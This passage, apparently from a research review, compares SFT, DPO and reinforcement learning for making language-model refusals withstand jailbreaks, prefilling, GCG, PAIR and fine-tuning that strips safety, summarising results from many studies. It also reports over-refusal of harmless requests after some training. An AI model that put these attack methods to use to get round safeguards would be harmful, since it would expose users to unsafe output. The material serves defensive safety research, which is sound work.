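### A case where DPO teaches recovery better

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking for a different kind of recovery. They trained models to produce a reset marker after starting a harmful answer. The software then deletes everything before the marker, so the user sees only the new answer.

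They started from pretrained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to avoid the influence of earlier safety training. For safety examples, they selected 1,367 pairs from HH-RLHF in which a classifier rated the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. These pairs made up about 10% of their data. They ran SFT and then DPO, with and without the backtracking examples, and tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts.

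Without backtracking, DPO barely changed the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests. Gemma's rate was 10.6% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, and Llama's was 5.3% and then 5.2%. The models were easy to attack after both stages. Prefilling had an ASR of 50.4% on Gemma and 85.0% on Llama. GCG, this time searching against the trained models, reached 77.0% on Gemma and 62.5% on Llama.

The team reports that SFT alone still gave only limited protection against attacks when the training data included backtracking examples. Llama used the reset marker in 0.2% of its answers to the plain harmful prompts after SFT, and in 49.9% after DPO. DPO lowered the attack success rate for prefilling to 2.6% on Llama and 11.6% on Gemma.

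DPO probably worked so well because of how the team built the pairs. The preferred answer was a harmful beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected answer continued the same beginning with more harmful text. Since both answers share the beginning, its probability cancels out of DPO's margin, and the loss acts only on what the model does next. In an ordinary pair, much of the margin can come from the first token.

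This experiment favored DPO over SFT because the DPO models had more training, having already gone through SFT, and because DPO made them reset too readily, sometimes after safe text. But the experiment still shows that DPO can teach robust recovery when the preference pairs are designed for it.

Adding reinforcement learning to a similar method doesn't clearly help against harmful text inserted into the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) reports an ASR of 3% to 6% for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models trained with SFT to backtrack, and 3% to 7% for models also trained with reinforcement learning. The ordinary instruction-tuned models had rates of 68% to 81%. However, the researchers report that reinforcement learning helped against a version of GCG adapted to the defence.

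SFT also does not protect against prefilling unless the training data includes suitable examples. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), a modified form of SFT that trains the model to adopt a safe role had an average prefilling ASR of 23.3% on Gemma2-2B and 16.5% on Llama3.1-8B. Ordinary SFT had more than twice those rates. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that a model trained by SFT to check the safety of a draft answer resisted prefilling better than one trained with DPO, but the two models learned from different data.

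### The same refusals, with and without a rejected answer

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) matched the answers used for SFT and DPO more closely than the other studies did. They collected cases in which a model refused a plain harmful request but complied with the same request inside a jailbreak. For SFT, they trained the model to answer the jailbreak with its own refusal. For DPO, they used the same refusal as the preferred answer and the model's harmful response to the jailbreak as the rejected one.

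They had between 830 and 1,330 examples per model and tried several learning rates for each method. They then tested the models on 1,068 jailbreaks built from ClearHarm and 2,040 built from WildguardTest, both sets of harmful requests. Some of the jailbreaks used techniques from the training data, and others used new ones. The last two columns show the share of 105 harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that the models answered.

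| Model | ClearHarm ASR, SFT | ClearHarm ASR, DPO | WildguardTest ASR, SFT | WildguardTest ASR, DPO | Harmless answered, SFT | Harmless answered, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.8% | 21.3% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.5% | 1.8% | 17.4% | 13.3% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.7% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 23.6% | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 5.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 89.4% | 76.2% |
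| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 73.1% | 63.8% |

Both methods greatly reduced the ClearHarm ASR, which was between 54.4% and 88.8% before training. The 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap in five of the ten comparisons. DPO had the lower ASR in four of these, all on Gemma 2 27B and the two Gemma 3 models, and SFT had the lower ASR in one. These results are some evidence that DPO's rejected answer helps against jailbreak prompts.

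DPO models also answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak requests than SFT models in all five cases, with the largest drops on Gemma 3 27B and Gemini. With only 105 requests, the confidence intervals for each model overlap. Part of DPO's advantage under attack may therefore come from refusing more often in general. The results were less consistent on 86 harmless XSTest requests, where DPO answered fewer than SFT on two models, more on two and the same number on one.

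Irpan and colleagues also ran SFT on refusals written by older models, which made more difference than switching to DPO did. On Gemma 3 4B, this cut the ClearHarm ASR to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for SFT on the model's own refusals. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older models' refusals did worse, with an ASR of 11.2% compared with 2.9%. The text of the refusals matters here, as the data hypothesis predicts, but a model's own wording isn't always best.

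### How quickly the methods learn about new jailbreaks

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. They varied the number of training examples of each jailbreak from 0 to 160. Each training set had 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless requests.

The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, averaged over 60 new harmful requests, for two of the jailbreaks. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly revises the prompt based on the target's replies. Trigger removal, which the team devised, rephrases a request to avoid the words that most strongly trigger a refusal.

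| Jailbreak and training | No examples | 10 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, SFT | 0.744 | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR, DPO | 0.744 | 0.419 | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| PAIR, SFT then DPO | 0.744 | 0.233 | 0.075 | 0.000 |
| Trigger removal, SFT | 0.677 | 0.375 | 0.194 | 0.031 |
| Trigger removal, DPO | 0.677 | 0.450 | 0.369 | 0.213 |
| Trigger removal, SFT then DPO | 0.677 | 0.450 | 0.398 | 0.142 |

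SFT needed fewer examples than DPO to train models to resist both jailbreaks. The two methods ended up equal against PAIR, but DPO remained well behind against trigger removal. Running SFT before DPO improved DPO's results in most cases.

However, according to the paper's appendix, the SFT models were trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, not to write refusals. A short label is easier to learn than a full refusal, and a model that replies with a label can't score as harmful. Pan and colleagues therefore show that a model can quickly learn to classify jailbreaks, but not that SFT refusals are more robust than DPO refusals.

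SFT also made the model more cautious. With 160 examples of each jailbreak, the SFT model handled 88.1% of harmless OR-Bench requests correctly, down from 95.7% before training, while the DPO model reached 98.3%. The two studies that trained SFT on real refusals found the opposite pattern, so DPO doesn't inherently cause over-refusal. The DPO data here included harmless requests where a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal, which directly teaches the model not to refuse too much.

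### Adding DPO after SFT

Developers usually run DPO after SFT, so it is also useful to compare a model before and after DPO. Hu and colleagues did this for four base models and averaged the ASR over 20 jailbreak styles, including persuasion, encoded text and translation. They also tested SFT on examples that explain the reasoning behind each answer.

| Average ASR | Safety SFT | Safety SFT, then DPO | SFT with safety reasoning |
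|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% |

DPO made every model much more robust, but it was an additional training stage that used adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. A second round of SFT on refusals to those prompts might have achieved something similar. Adding reasoning to the SFT data also removed much of the gap, and on Llama-2-7B it worked better than adding DPO. After DPO, that model was weak mostly in other languages, where the ASR was still 26.4%.

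When the preference data are about general helpfulness, DPO can make a model less safe. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compares released models with and without a general-purpose DPO stage and finds that the SFT versions were usually 10% to 40% more robust. Under one jailbreak, the SFT version of H2O-Danube-1.8B had a 31% lower ASR than the DPO version.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finds a similar loss without any attack. After DPO on human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, two SFT models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points on average. The smaller drop was in the model whose pretraining had ended with safety-related text. So SFT followed by DPO can make a model much safer or less safe, depending on what the preferences reward.

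### Whether hosted models still accept prefilled answers

Of the attacks in these experiments, prefilling most clearly separates the methods, but it no longer works through the usual interfaces of Anthropic's recent models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent-building software, states that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilled answers on any of the services it covers. The *Model Migration Guide* for Claude states that such requests return an error on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, a user quoted the error message in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026). The message requires a conversation to end with a message from the user.

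This restriction applies to Claude, and other companies set their own rules. It also doesn't protect open models, so resistance to prefilling still matters for them.

### Which attacks separate the methods

Under prefilling, SFT with recovery examples did better than DPO in the most direct comparison, and the ablation suggests that the examples alone don't explain its advantage. But DPO did better when both answers in a pair continued from the same harmful beginning. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the training data covers the situation the attacker creates, and on how the loss uses that data.

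With jailbreak prompts, preference training tends to have the advantage instead. DPO had a modest lead over SFT when both were trained on the same refusals to jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests. The methods differed little against suffixes found on the original model and reused on the trained copies, and neither was consistently better against multi-turn attacks. These results don't support a general rule that preference training makes refusals more robust to attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

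## Controlled comparisons under further fine-tuning

Prefilling and jailbreaks don't change a model's weights, so they don't show how well refusals survive further training. The most detailed measurements of this are in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, where Zhang and colleagues argue that stock refusals are a major reason safety training is so fragile. They taught some models to refuse with SFT and others with DPO, then trained all of them on 10,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which made every model much less safe.

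### Before and after 10,000 harmless examples

For SFT, the team trained each of three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. In the simplest version, the answers to the harmful instructions came from a list of fixed refusals. For DPO, they trained three models that already followed instructions on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the dataset's preferred and rejected answers.

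They tested each model on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. An automatic judge scored the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Model and safety training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 49.3% | 74.8% | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 23.9% | 86.5% | 1.86 | 4.31 |
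| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 41.9% | 79.8% | 2.60 | 4.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 0.06% | 75.4% | 1.00 | 3.94 |
| Vicuna-7B, DPO | 7.6% | 48.5% | 1.28 | 2.85 |
| Alpaca-7B, DPO | 66.3% | 86.8% | 3.52 | 4.42 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct gave almost no harmful answers after DPO, but harmless fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers by 75 points, to three-quarters of the requests. The rate for the Mistral model trained with SFT rose by 63 points. The DPO model still ended 11 points lower than the SFT model and kept 25% of its safe answers, compared with 18% for the SFT model. DPO therefore looks less durable when measured by points lost, but slightly more durable when measured by the final rate or the share of safe answers kept.

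### Why this isn't a clean contest

The two methods had different starting points. Mistral-7B-Instruct had already had a round of instruction training that the SFT model hadn't. Vicuna was the most durable of the six, but some of its lasting refusals may come from SFT, since its larger version refused most harmful questions in Yang and colleagues' tests without any DPO.

The DPO models were trained on 10,000 safety prompts, ten times as many harmful requests as the SFT models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the DPO models' greater safety before further fine-tuning to preference-based optimisation, but the extra data could also explain it. Alpaca-7B was an exception, since it was less safe after DPO than any of the SFT models were after their safety training.

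The table counts scores of 3 and above as harmful for the SFT models, but only scores above 3 for the DPO models, which makes the DPO models look safer at both stages. The mean scores don't depend on this cutoff. On Mistral, the DPO model's mean is still slightly lower after further fine-tuning (3.94 against 4.31), though it rose by more.

Finally, these comparisons used harmless data, which weakens refusals only as a side effect, whereas harmful examples train a model directly against them. Tests on released models have shown that refusals can survive mild fine-tuning but collapse under a targeted attack, so a ranking from harmless data may not hold for harmful data.

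### One model, both methods

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a matched test in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training with SFT, using either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and separately trained a Llama-3.1 model with DPO. All three resulting models had an ASR of 0% on HEx-PHI. The team then fine-tuned these three models and the original model on harmless Alpaca data.

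| Added safety training | ASR before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

After 100 examples, the DPO model's ASR fell between those of the two SFT models, which were 26 points apart. The amount of SFT data therefore mattered more than the choice between SFT and DPO. In a separate run with 100 random examples, the model with more SFT data ended at 63.4%, so its lead over DPO is also small compared with the variation between runs.

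This is the best available evidence that DPO refusals aren't much more durable than SFT refusals, but the safety training differed in more than the loss. SFT made five passes over its data, while DPO made two, with a learning rate one-twentieth as high. These settings may suit each method, but the models had probably moved different distances from their starting point as a result.

The later fine-tuning was also unusually harsh. It updated all the weights at a higher learning rate than either kind of safety training had used, and it damaged more than refusals. With 100 examples, the original model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. When the team used LoRA instead, general knowledge barely changed, and the ASR was 24.5% for the model with 256 SFT examples, 11.0% for the one with 10,000 and 2.4% for the original model. LoRA separated the models better and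 changed their order, but the team didn't try it on the DPO model.

The DPO model's ASR hardly moved between 100 and 5,000 examples, so the damage had levelled off by the first measurement. If DPO refusals do last longer, the difference would appear below 100 examples. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar curve when they varied the harmless data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with harm rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Comparing two models at one point on such a curve can easily miss a difference in how fast they reached that point.

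### Stock refusals as outliers

If the method matters this little, the text of the refusals is an obvious alternative. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is an outlier in the model's output. By this they mean that the original model gives the text a low probability, and that the text hardly depends on the request. They measure the first property with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × log P(answer | request))

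Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 4 means the original model gave the answer's tokens a typical probability of one in four. For the second property, they measure how much answers to different requests overlap.

One experiment tests whether a model learns a stock refusal the same way it learns any fixed string. The team trained the model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a natural response written for that request. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced both fixed texts almost perfectly, including on requests it hadn't trained on, but it never closely matched the natural responses.

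This shows that a model can learn to produce a refusal while learning nothing about the request except that it is harmful. It doesn't show that natural responses are harder to learn, because the score measured overlap with one reference text. A model could write an excellent refusal to a new request that overlaps very little with that text.

The second experiment measured how strongly training on each kind of answer would change the model's weights. For four harmful requests, the team calculated the gradient at the output layer without updating the model. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each gradient and the fixed refusal's gradient, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

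| Answer to be learned | Loss | Gradient norm | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.1%, and a loss of 1.23 to about 29%. The model was already close to writing the natural response, so it needed only a small change. The fixed refusal needed a change eight times as large, about the same as for a meaningless string. Adding a standard explanation to the refusal closed only part of the gap, so length alone probably doesn't explain why natural responses differ.

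The gradients don't measure forgetting. A large gradient at the start of safety training means that the model's behaviour is far from the target. A trained behaviour so different from the model's original behaviour could plausibly be the first to disappear under further training on something else, but this is a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements can't separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and probability under the original model.

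The outlier explanation doesn't depend on the loss function. If the preferred answer in every DPO pair is "I cannot help with that", DPO trains the model to give the same outlier response that SFT would. If this explanation is right, preference training makes refusals harder to remove than SFT does only when it leads to different refusals, as it might when a model samples its own answers.

### Changing the refusals instead of the method

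The team tested their account by replacing the standard answers with more natural ones. For SFT, they weakened an instruction-tuned model's tendency to use stock refusals, then asked it to analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly. For Llama, the resulting answers averaged 117 words, and 0.2% opened with a conventional refusal phrase. Without the weakening step, the answers averaged 36 words, and 93.9% opened that way.

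For DPO, they sampled 50 answers to each prompt from the model itself, then used one scoring model to rate helpfulness and another to rate harm. The preferred answer was both safe and helpful, and the rejected answer was usually the most harmful of the 50.

| Model and method | Harmful before, natural answers | Harmful after, natural answers | Improvement in final rate over standard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
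| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 28.8% | 58.7% | 16.1 points |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 10.5% | 70.1% | 16.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 35.1% | 60.6% | 19.2 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 0.2% | 71.3% | 4.1 points |
| Vicuna-7B, DPO | 3.5% | 45.8% | 2.7 points |
| Alpaca-7B, DPO | 58.1% | 84.4% | 2.4 points |

Natural answers helped under both methods, but far more under SFT. Alpaca-7B had written the answers in the standard DPO data, so they were already varied rather than stock refusals, which probably left less to improve. Much of the SFT gain came from dropping the fixed list. Training on an instruction-tuned model's usual replies, including their stock openings, lowered the final rate by 11 to 13 points.

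Changing the wording of the refusals reversed the order of SFT and DPO on Mistral. With natural answers, the SFT model's mean harm score after the harmless fine-tuning was 3.67, compared with 3.94 for standard DPO and 3.79 for DPO with natural answers. Because the ranking depends on the text of the refusals, it is poor evidence about the effect of the loss. The result also doesn't prove that SFT is the better method, since the starting models and data still differ.

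The advantage also appeared when the later data were mathematics problems instead of general instructions. After training on 7,473 GSM8K problems, the Llama model with fixed refusals refused 16.2% of AdvBench requests, down from 60.6%. The model with natural answers refused 34.2%, down from 67.7%, so it kept about half of its original refusal rate, compared with about a quarter for the model with fixed refusals.

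The team checked whether longer answers could leak harmful details or simply sound safer to a judge. Two other judging methods also rated the natural version safest, and it refused harmless requests about as often as the fixed version (9.6% and 9.2%). Natural answers were slightly less likely to contain at least moderately specific harmful content (20.8% against 23.5%), but more likely to under a stricter definition (5.2% against 4.0%). These checks preceded the later fine-tuning, so they concern the quality of the refusals more than their durability.

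### How far perplexity predicts retention

If improbable text makes refusals fragile, answers with lower perplexity should last longer under further fine-tuning. Within each of the three SFT settings, the correlation between perplexity and the rise in harm was between 0.49 and 0.67. Across the pooled settings, it fell to 0.28, so perplexity accounted for about 8% of the variation. Below a perplexity of about 3, making answers more probable brought no proportional benefit.

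The measure of retention may have distorted these figures. It was the rise in the mean harm score, which can't be large for a model that is already unsafe. On Llama-3-8B, for example, fixed refusals combined with recovery examples had nearly the same perplexity as natural answers (3.59 and 3.58). The harm score rose by only 0.15 for the model trained on the first and by 0.99 for the model trained on the second. But the first model was already giving harmful answers to 77.4% of requests before the later training began.

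A smaller DPO experiment on Alpaca-7B is more informative because it held the pool of candidate answers constant and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred answer from the safe ones.

| Preferred answer | Harmful after DPO | Harmful after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Helpful and safe (the team's usual rule) | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
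| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |

Choosing the most probable answers gave the worst starting safety but the best final safety, while choosing at random did best at first and then lost its lead. Starting safety is a poor guide to durability even within one method. The effect is real but modest, at 7 points between the extremes, and the team's own rule did no better than picking a safe answer at random. The usual rule also gave much lower harm rates here than in the main experiment with Alpaca-7B, where they were 58.1% and 84.4%, so details of the DPO setup can evidently matter more than the choice of answer.

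### Similarity between safety data and later data

How well refusals survive further fine-tuning also depends on the fine-tuning data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that this data weakens refusals more when it resembles the safety data. They trained their own chat models from Llama-2 base models, using only SFT, so they knew exactly which safety examples each model had seen. These examples paired harmful prompts from BeaverTails with safe replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

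To measure similarity, they ran every example through a chat model without safety training and compared its internal state at the last token. They then picked the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to a given later dataset, the same number of the least similar, and a random set. Models trained on the 5,000 most similar or 5,000 least similar examples were equally safe at first, with about 7% harmful answers on Llama-2-7B.

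After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.7% for the model with similar safety data and 39.7% for the one with dissimilar data. Adding some safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered the rates to 27.7% and 17.3%, widening the gap. The largest gap that Hsiung and colleagues highlight is 10.33 points. Most gaps were smaller, and many would be within sampling error on their own, but the model with dissimilar data was safer in 23 of the 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B.

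The one exception is the case closest to a real attack, in which the later data were 100 openly harmful examples and no defence was added. The models trained on 5,000 safety examples ended at 67.0% (similar) and 69.7% (dissimilar). With 1,000 safety examples, both ended at about 76%, as did a model with no safety training, so the attack had erased the whole benefit of the safety data regardless of how it was chosen. On the larger Llama-2-13B, dissimilar data still helped by 4 to 12 points under the same attack, though those models were also somewhat safer before the attack.

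More safety data made refusals last longer under further training on harmless data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B's rate was 56.3% with 1,000 random safety examples, 41.3% with 5,000 and 32.3% with all of the roughly 7,700. Ji and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in their work on elasticity, where models with more safety training ended up worse.

Using different safety data for SFT and DPO could bias a comparison between them if one set is more similar to the later fine-tuning data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the later data came from the Alpaca dataset, and the standard DPO pairs consisted of answers by a model trained on Alpaca. The DPO safety data may therefore have been unusually similar to the later data, which would have made DPO look less durable than it is.

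The choice of later fine-tuning examples also matters. Guo, Chen and colleagues selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful fine-tuning. For the model with 256 SFT safety examples, this lowered the final ASR from 83.0% to 54.2%, which still left more than half of the answers harmful. A second selection method lowered it to 61.8% for the same model but slightly raised it for the model with 10,000 safety examples.

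### Restoring safety after it has gone

Preference training looks stronger at restoring refusals that a model has lost. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it in six ways, then tried to restore it with four forms of SFT and with DPO and ORPO. They tested the resulting models on 1,900 unsafe questions, and three automatic judges voted on each answer.

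On Llama, DPO restored the most safety after four of the six removals, but it also caused a notable drop in general ability. On Gemma, which had resisted most of the removals, no method was clearly best. When a model had lost little safety, restoration sometimes made it less safe, much as Gong and colleagues' repair had done to Llama 2.

Zhang, Li and colleagues think DPO did well because it teaches the model a general preference for harmlessness, while SFT teaches it to copy the surface of the training answers. The quality of those answers may be a simpler explanation. They came from the same family of data in which Kumar and colleagues' judge rated most preferred answers unsafe. SFT trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer, including its faults. DPO only trains the model to favor that answer over the rejected one, so it can help even when neither answer is good.

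The team tested durability by removing and restoring Llama's safety five times in a row. Each restoration tended to leave the model a little less safe than the last, while the removals also became less effective and general ability slowly declined. But they used ORPO for every step, so this doesn't show whether safety restored with DPO would outlast safety restored with SFT.

Even SFT can restore refusals weakened by harmless fine-tuning with few safety examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only 10 to return their SFT models to an ASR of 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" recovered part of the lost safety without any training, cutting the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% for the model trained on 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model trained on 256. Harmless fine-tuning had evidently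 weakened the models' tendency to start a refusal more than their ability to complete one.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train one base model with SFT, with DPO, and with PPO or GRPO, then count the harmful examples needed to remove each version's refusals. No published experiment seems to have done this, and the studies above each leave out part of it. Guo, Chen and colleagues matched SFT with DPO but used only harmless later data, and they note that they did not test PPO. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO to future work. Hsiung and colleagues used harmful examples, but only on models trained with SFT. Zhang, Li and colleagues left out RLHF because of its cost.

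Research on defences against harmful fine-tuning doesn't fill the gap, because it mostly compares specially designed methods. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safety survives tampering, includes seven defences that act during safety training. One of them, Booster, adds a loss term that limits how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker. Another, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked version stays safe. *Antibody* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim that moves the model to a region where the loss on harmful examples is flat and their gradients have less effect.

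All three methods include resistance to later training in their objective. Ordinary SFT and DPO optimize only the model's current answers, so any resistance they produce is a by-product.

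## Experiments with online reinforcement learning

DPO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of answers, so they leave open whether refusals are more durable when a model trains on the answers it currently gives. Since 2025, several groups have compared online training with SFT, mostly on reasoning models. Their experiments often change three things at once:

- **Reward:** the model learns from a score for each answer instead of copying a written one.
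- **On-policy samples:** the training text comes from the current version of the model, not from a fixed dataset.
- **Visible reasoning:** the model thinks through the request in writing before it refuses or complies.

Any of these could make refusals more robust, and they can occur separately. For example, SFT on a larger model's reasoning about the scam-email request adds visible reasoning without a reward or on-policy samples.

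### Reinforcement learning with reasoning

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, combined all three in a recipe called TARS. They first gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct a light round of SFT on about 3,600 answers from DeepSeek-R1, each with its reasoning. The answers didn't all have to be safe, since this stage mainly taught the model to reason before answering. A low learning rate and only three passes over the data kept the model's own answers varied.

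The team then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with eight sampled answers per prompt. Some prompts were harmful, some were harmless, and some were harmless but looked suspicious. The reward depended on the type of prompt:

reward = format × safety score, for harmful prompts

reward = format × helpfulness score, for harmless prompts

The format term is 1 if the model marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise. For the safety score, a moderation tool rates the final answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. The score is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. A scam email with a top rating of 0.8 would score 0.2, while a refusal with a top rating of 0.02 would score 1. When the team trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly levelled off, the answers became very short, and the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

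Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives that used the same prompts and a similar amount of computation. The SFT model learned from eight DeepSeek-R1 answers per prompt. The DPO model learned from eight answers per prompt, ranked by the reward and paired, with an added SFT loss on the preferred ones. The third model used reinforcement learning but without reasoning in either stage.

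They attacked all the models with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively. Every attack except PAP searched against the trained model itself. On average, TARS had the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better than SFT with reasoning. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the SFT and DPO models.

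The next table compares TARS and SFT models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Result | TARS | SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning completed under GCG | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG ASR, reasoning completed | 7.2% | 17.3% |
| GCG ASR, reasoning not completed | 16.2% | 21.1% |
| Reasoning completed under PAIR | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR ASR, reasoning completed | 5.6% | 27.0% |

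Combining the GCG rows gives an overall ASR of about 10% for TARS and 18% for SFT. The gap under PAIR is much larger.

The scoring somewhat favours reasoning models. When a model finished its reasoning, the judge scored only the text after it. Under GCG, TARS sometimes wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, followed by a safe one, and this counted as a successful defence. Kim and colleagues think this helps explain why SFT with reasoning did better than reinforcement learning without reasoning under GCG, even though SFT with reasoning did worse under PAIR.

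Visible reasoning helped in the comparison between the two reinforcement-learning models, which comes closest to isolating its effect. Comparing TARS with SFT holds reasoning constant, but the two differ in reward, sampling and the source of the training text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

Heavier SFT before reinforcement learning made the final balance worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a drop in the variety of the model's answers, which gave it fewer chances to discover helpful replies to harmless prompts. The toy case would suggest the same result, but for a different reason.

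### How steady the gains are

Visible reasoning doesn't make a model safer by itself. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. On the deception questions in AttaQ, a set of adversarial requests, the model's safety score was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.90 without.

They then trained reasoning models with SFT on three datasets of safe reasoning, and with reinforcement learning on prompts from one of them, STAR-1. The reward came from a general model of human preferences. They also included a preference method that learns from contrasting pairs in the R2D-R1 dataset. The table gives safety scores from 0 to 1 on AttaQ and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests.

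| Safety training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AttaQ | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Preference pairs, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

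Reinforcement learning scored highest in every column, but its lead over SFT on the same prompts was only 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT dataset changed scores by up to 0.39, and SFT on SafeChain even made Qwen3-8B much less safe.

SFT's gains also varied between models. Training on STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which started out safer. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, and they found that the DeepSeek model assigned those answers higher probabilities. Reinforcement learning doesn't need those answers, which may be why it also improved Granite in most categories, and this explanation fits the data hypothesis.

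Jia and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on only one set of prompts, so their evidence that its results are steady covers different models but not different prompts. A poor reward model or a poor choice of prompts might make it as erratic as SFT. They also didn't test over-refusal, so some of the gain on AIR-Bench could come from refusing more often in general. Reinforcement learning preserved reasoning ability slightly better than SFT, as the research on forgetting would predict.

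The design holds visible reasoning constant but changes the reward and the sampling together. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no targeted adversarial attacks, so their results show how safe the models are to begin with, not how hard that safety is to remove.

One of their measurements does concern what happens after an unsafe start. They gave each model reasoning that the original DeepSeek model had written in response to unsafe prompts, then measured its uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "but". Average entropy was 0.24 for the original model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. They interpret the lower entropy as less exploration of unsafe ideas. But it could also mean that a model is confidently continuing the unsafe reasoning, so the measurement doesn't establish that the model would recover.

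### On-policy training without a reward

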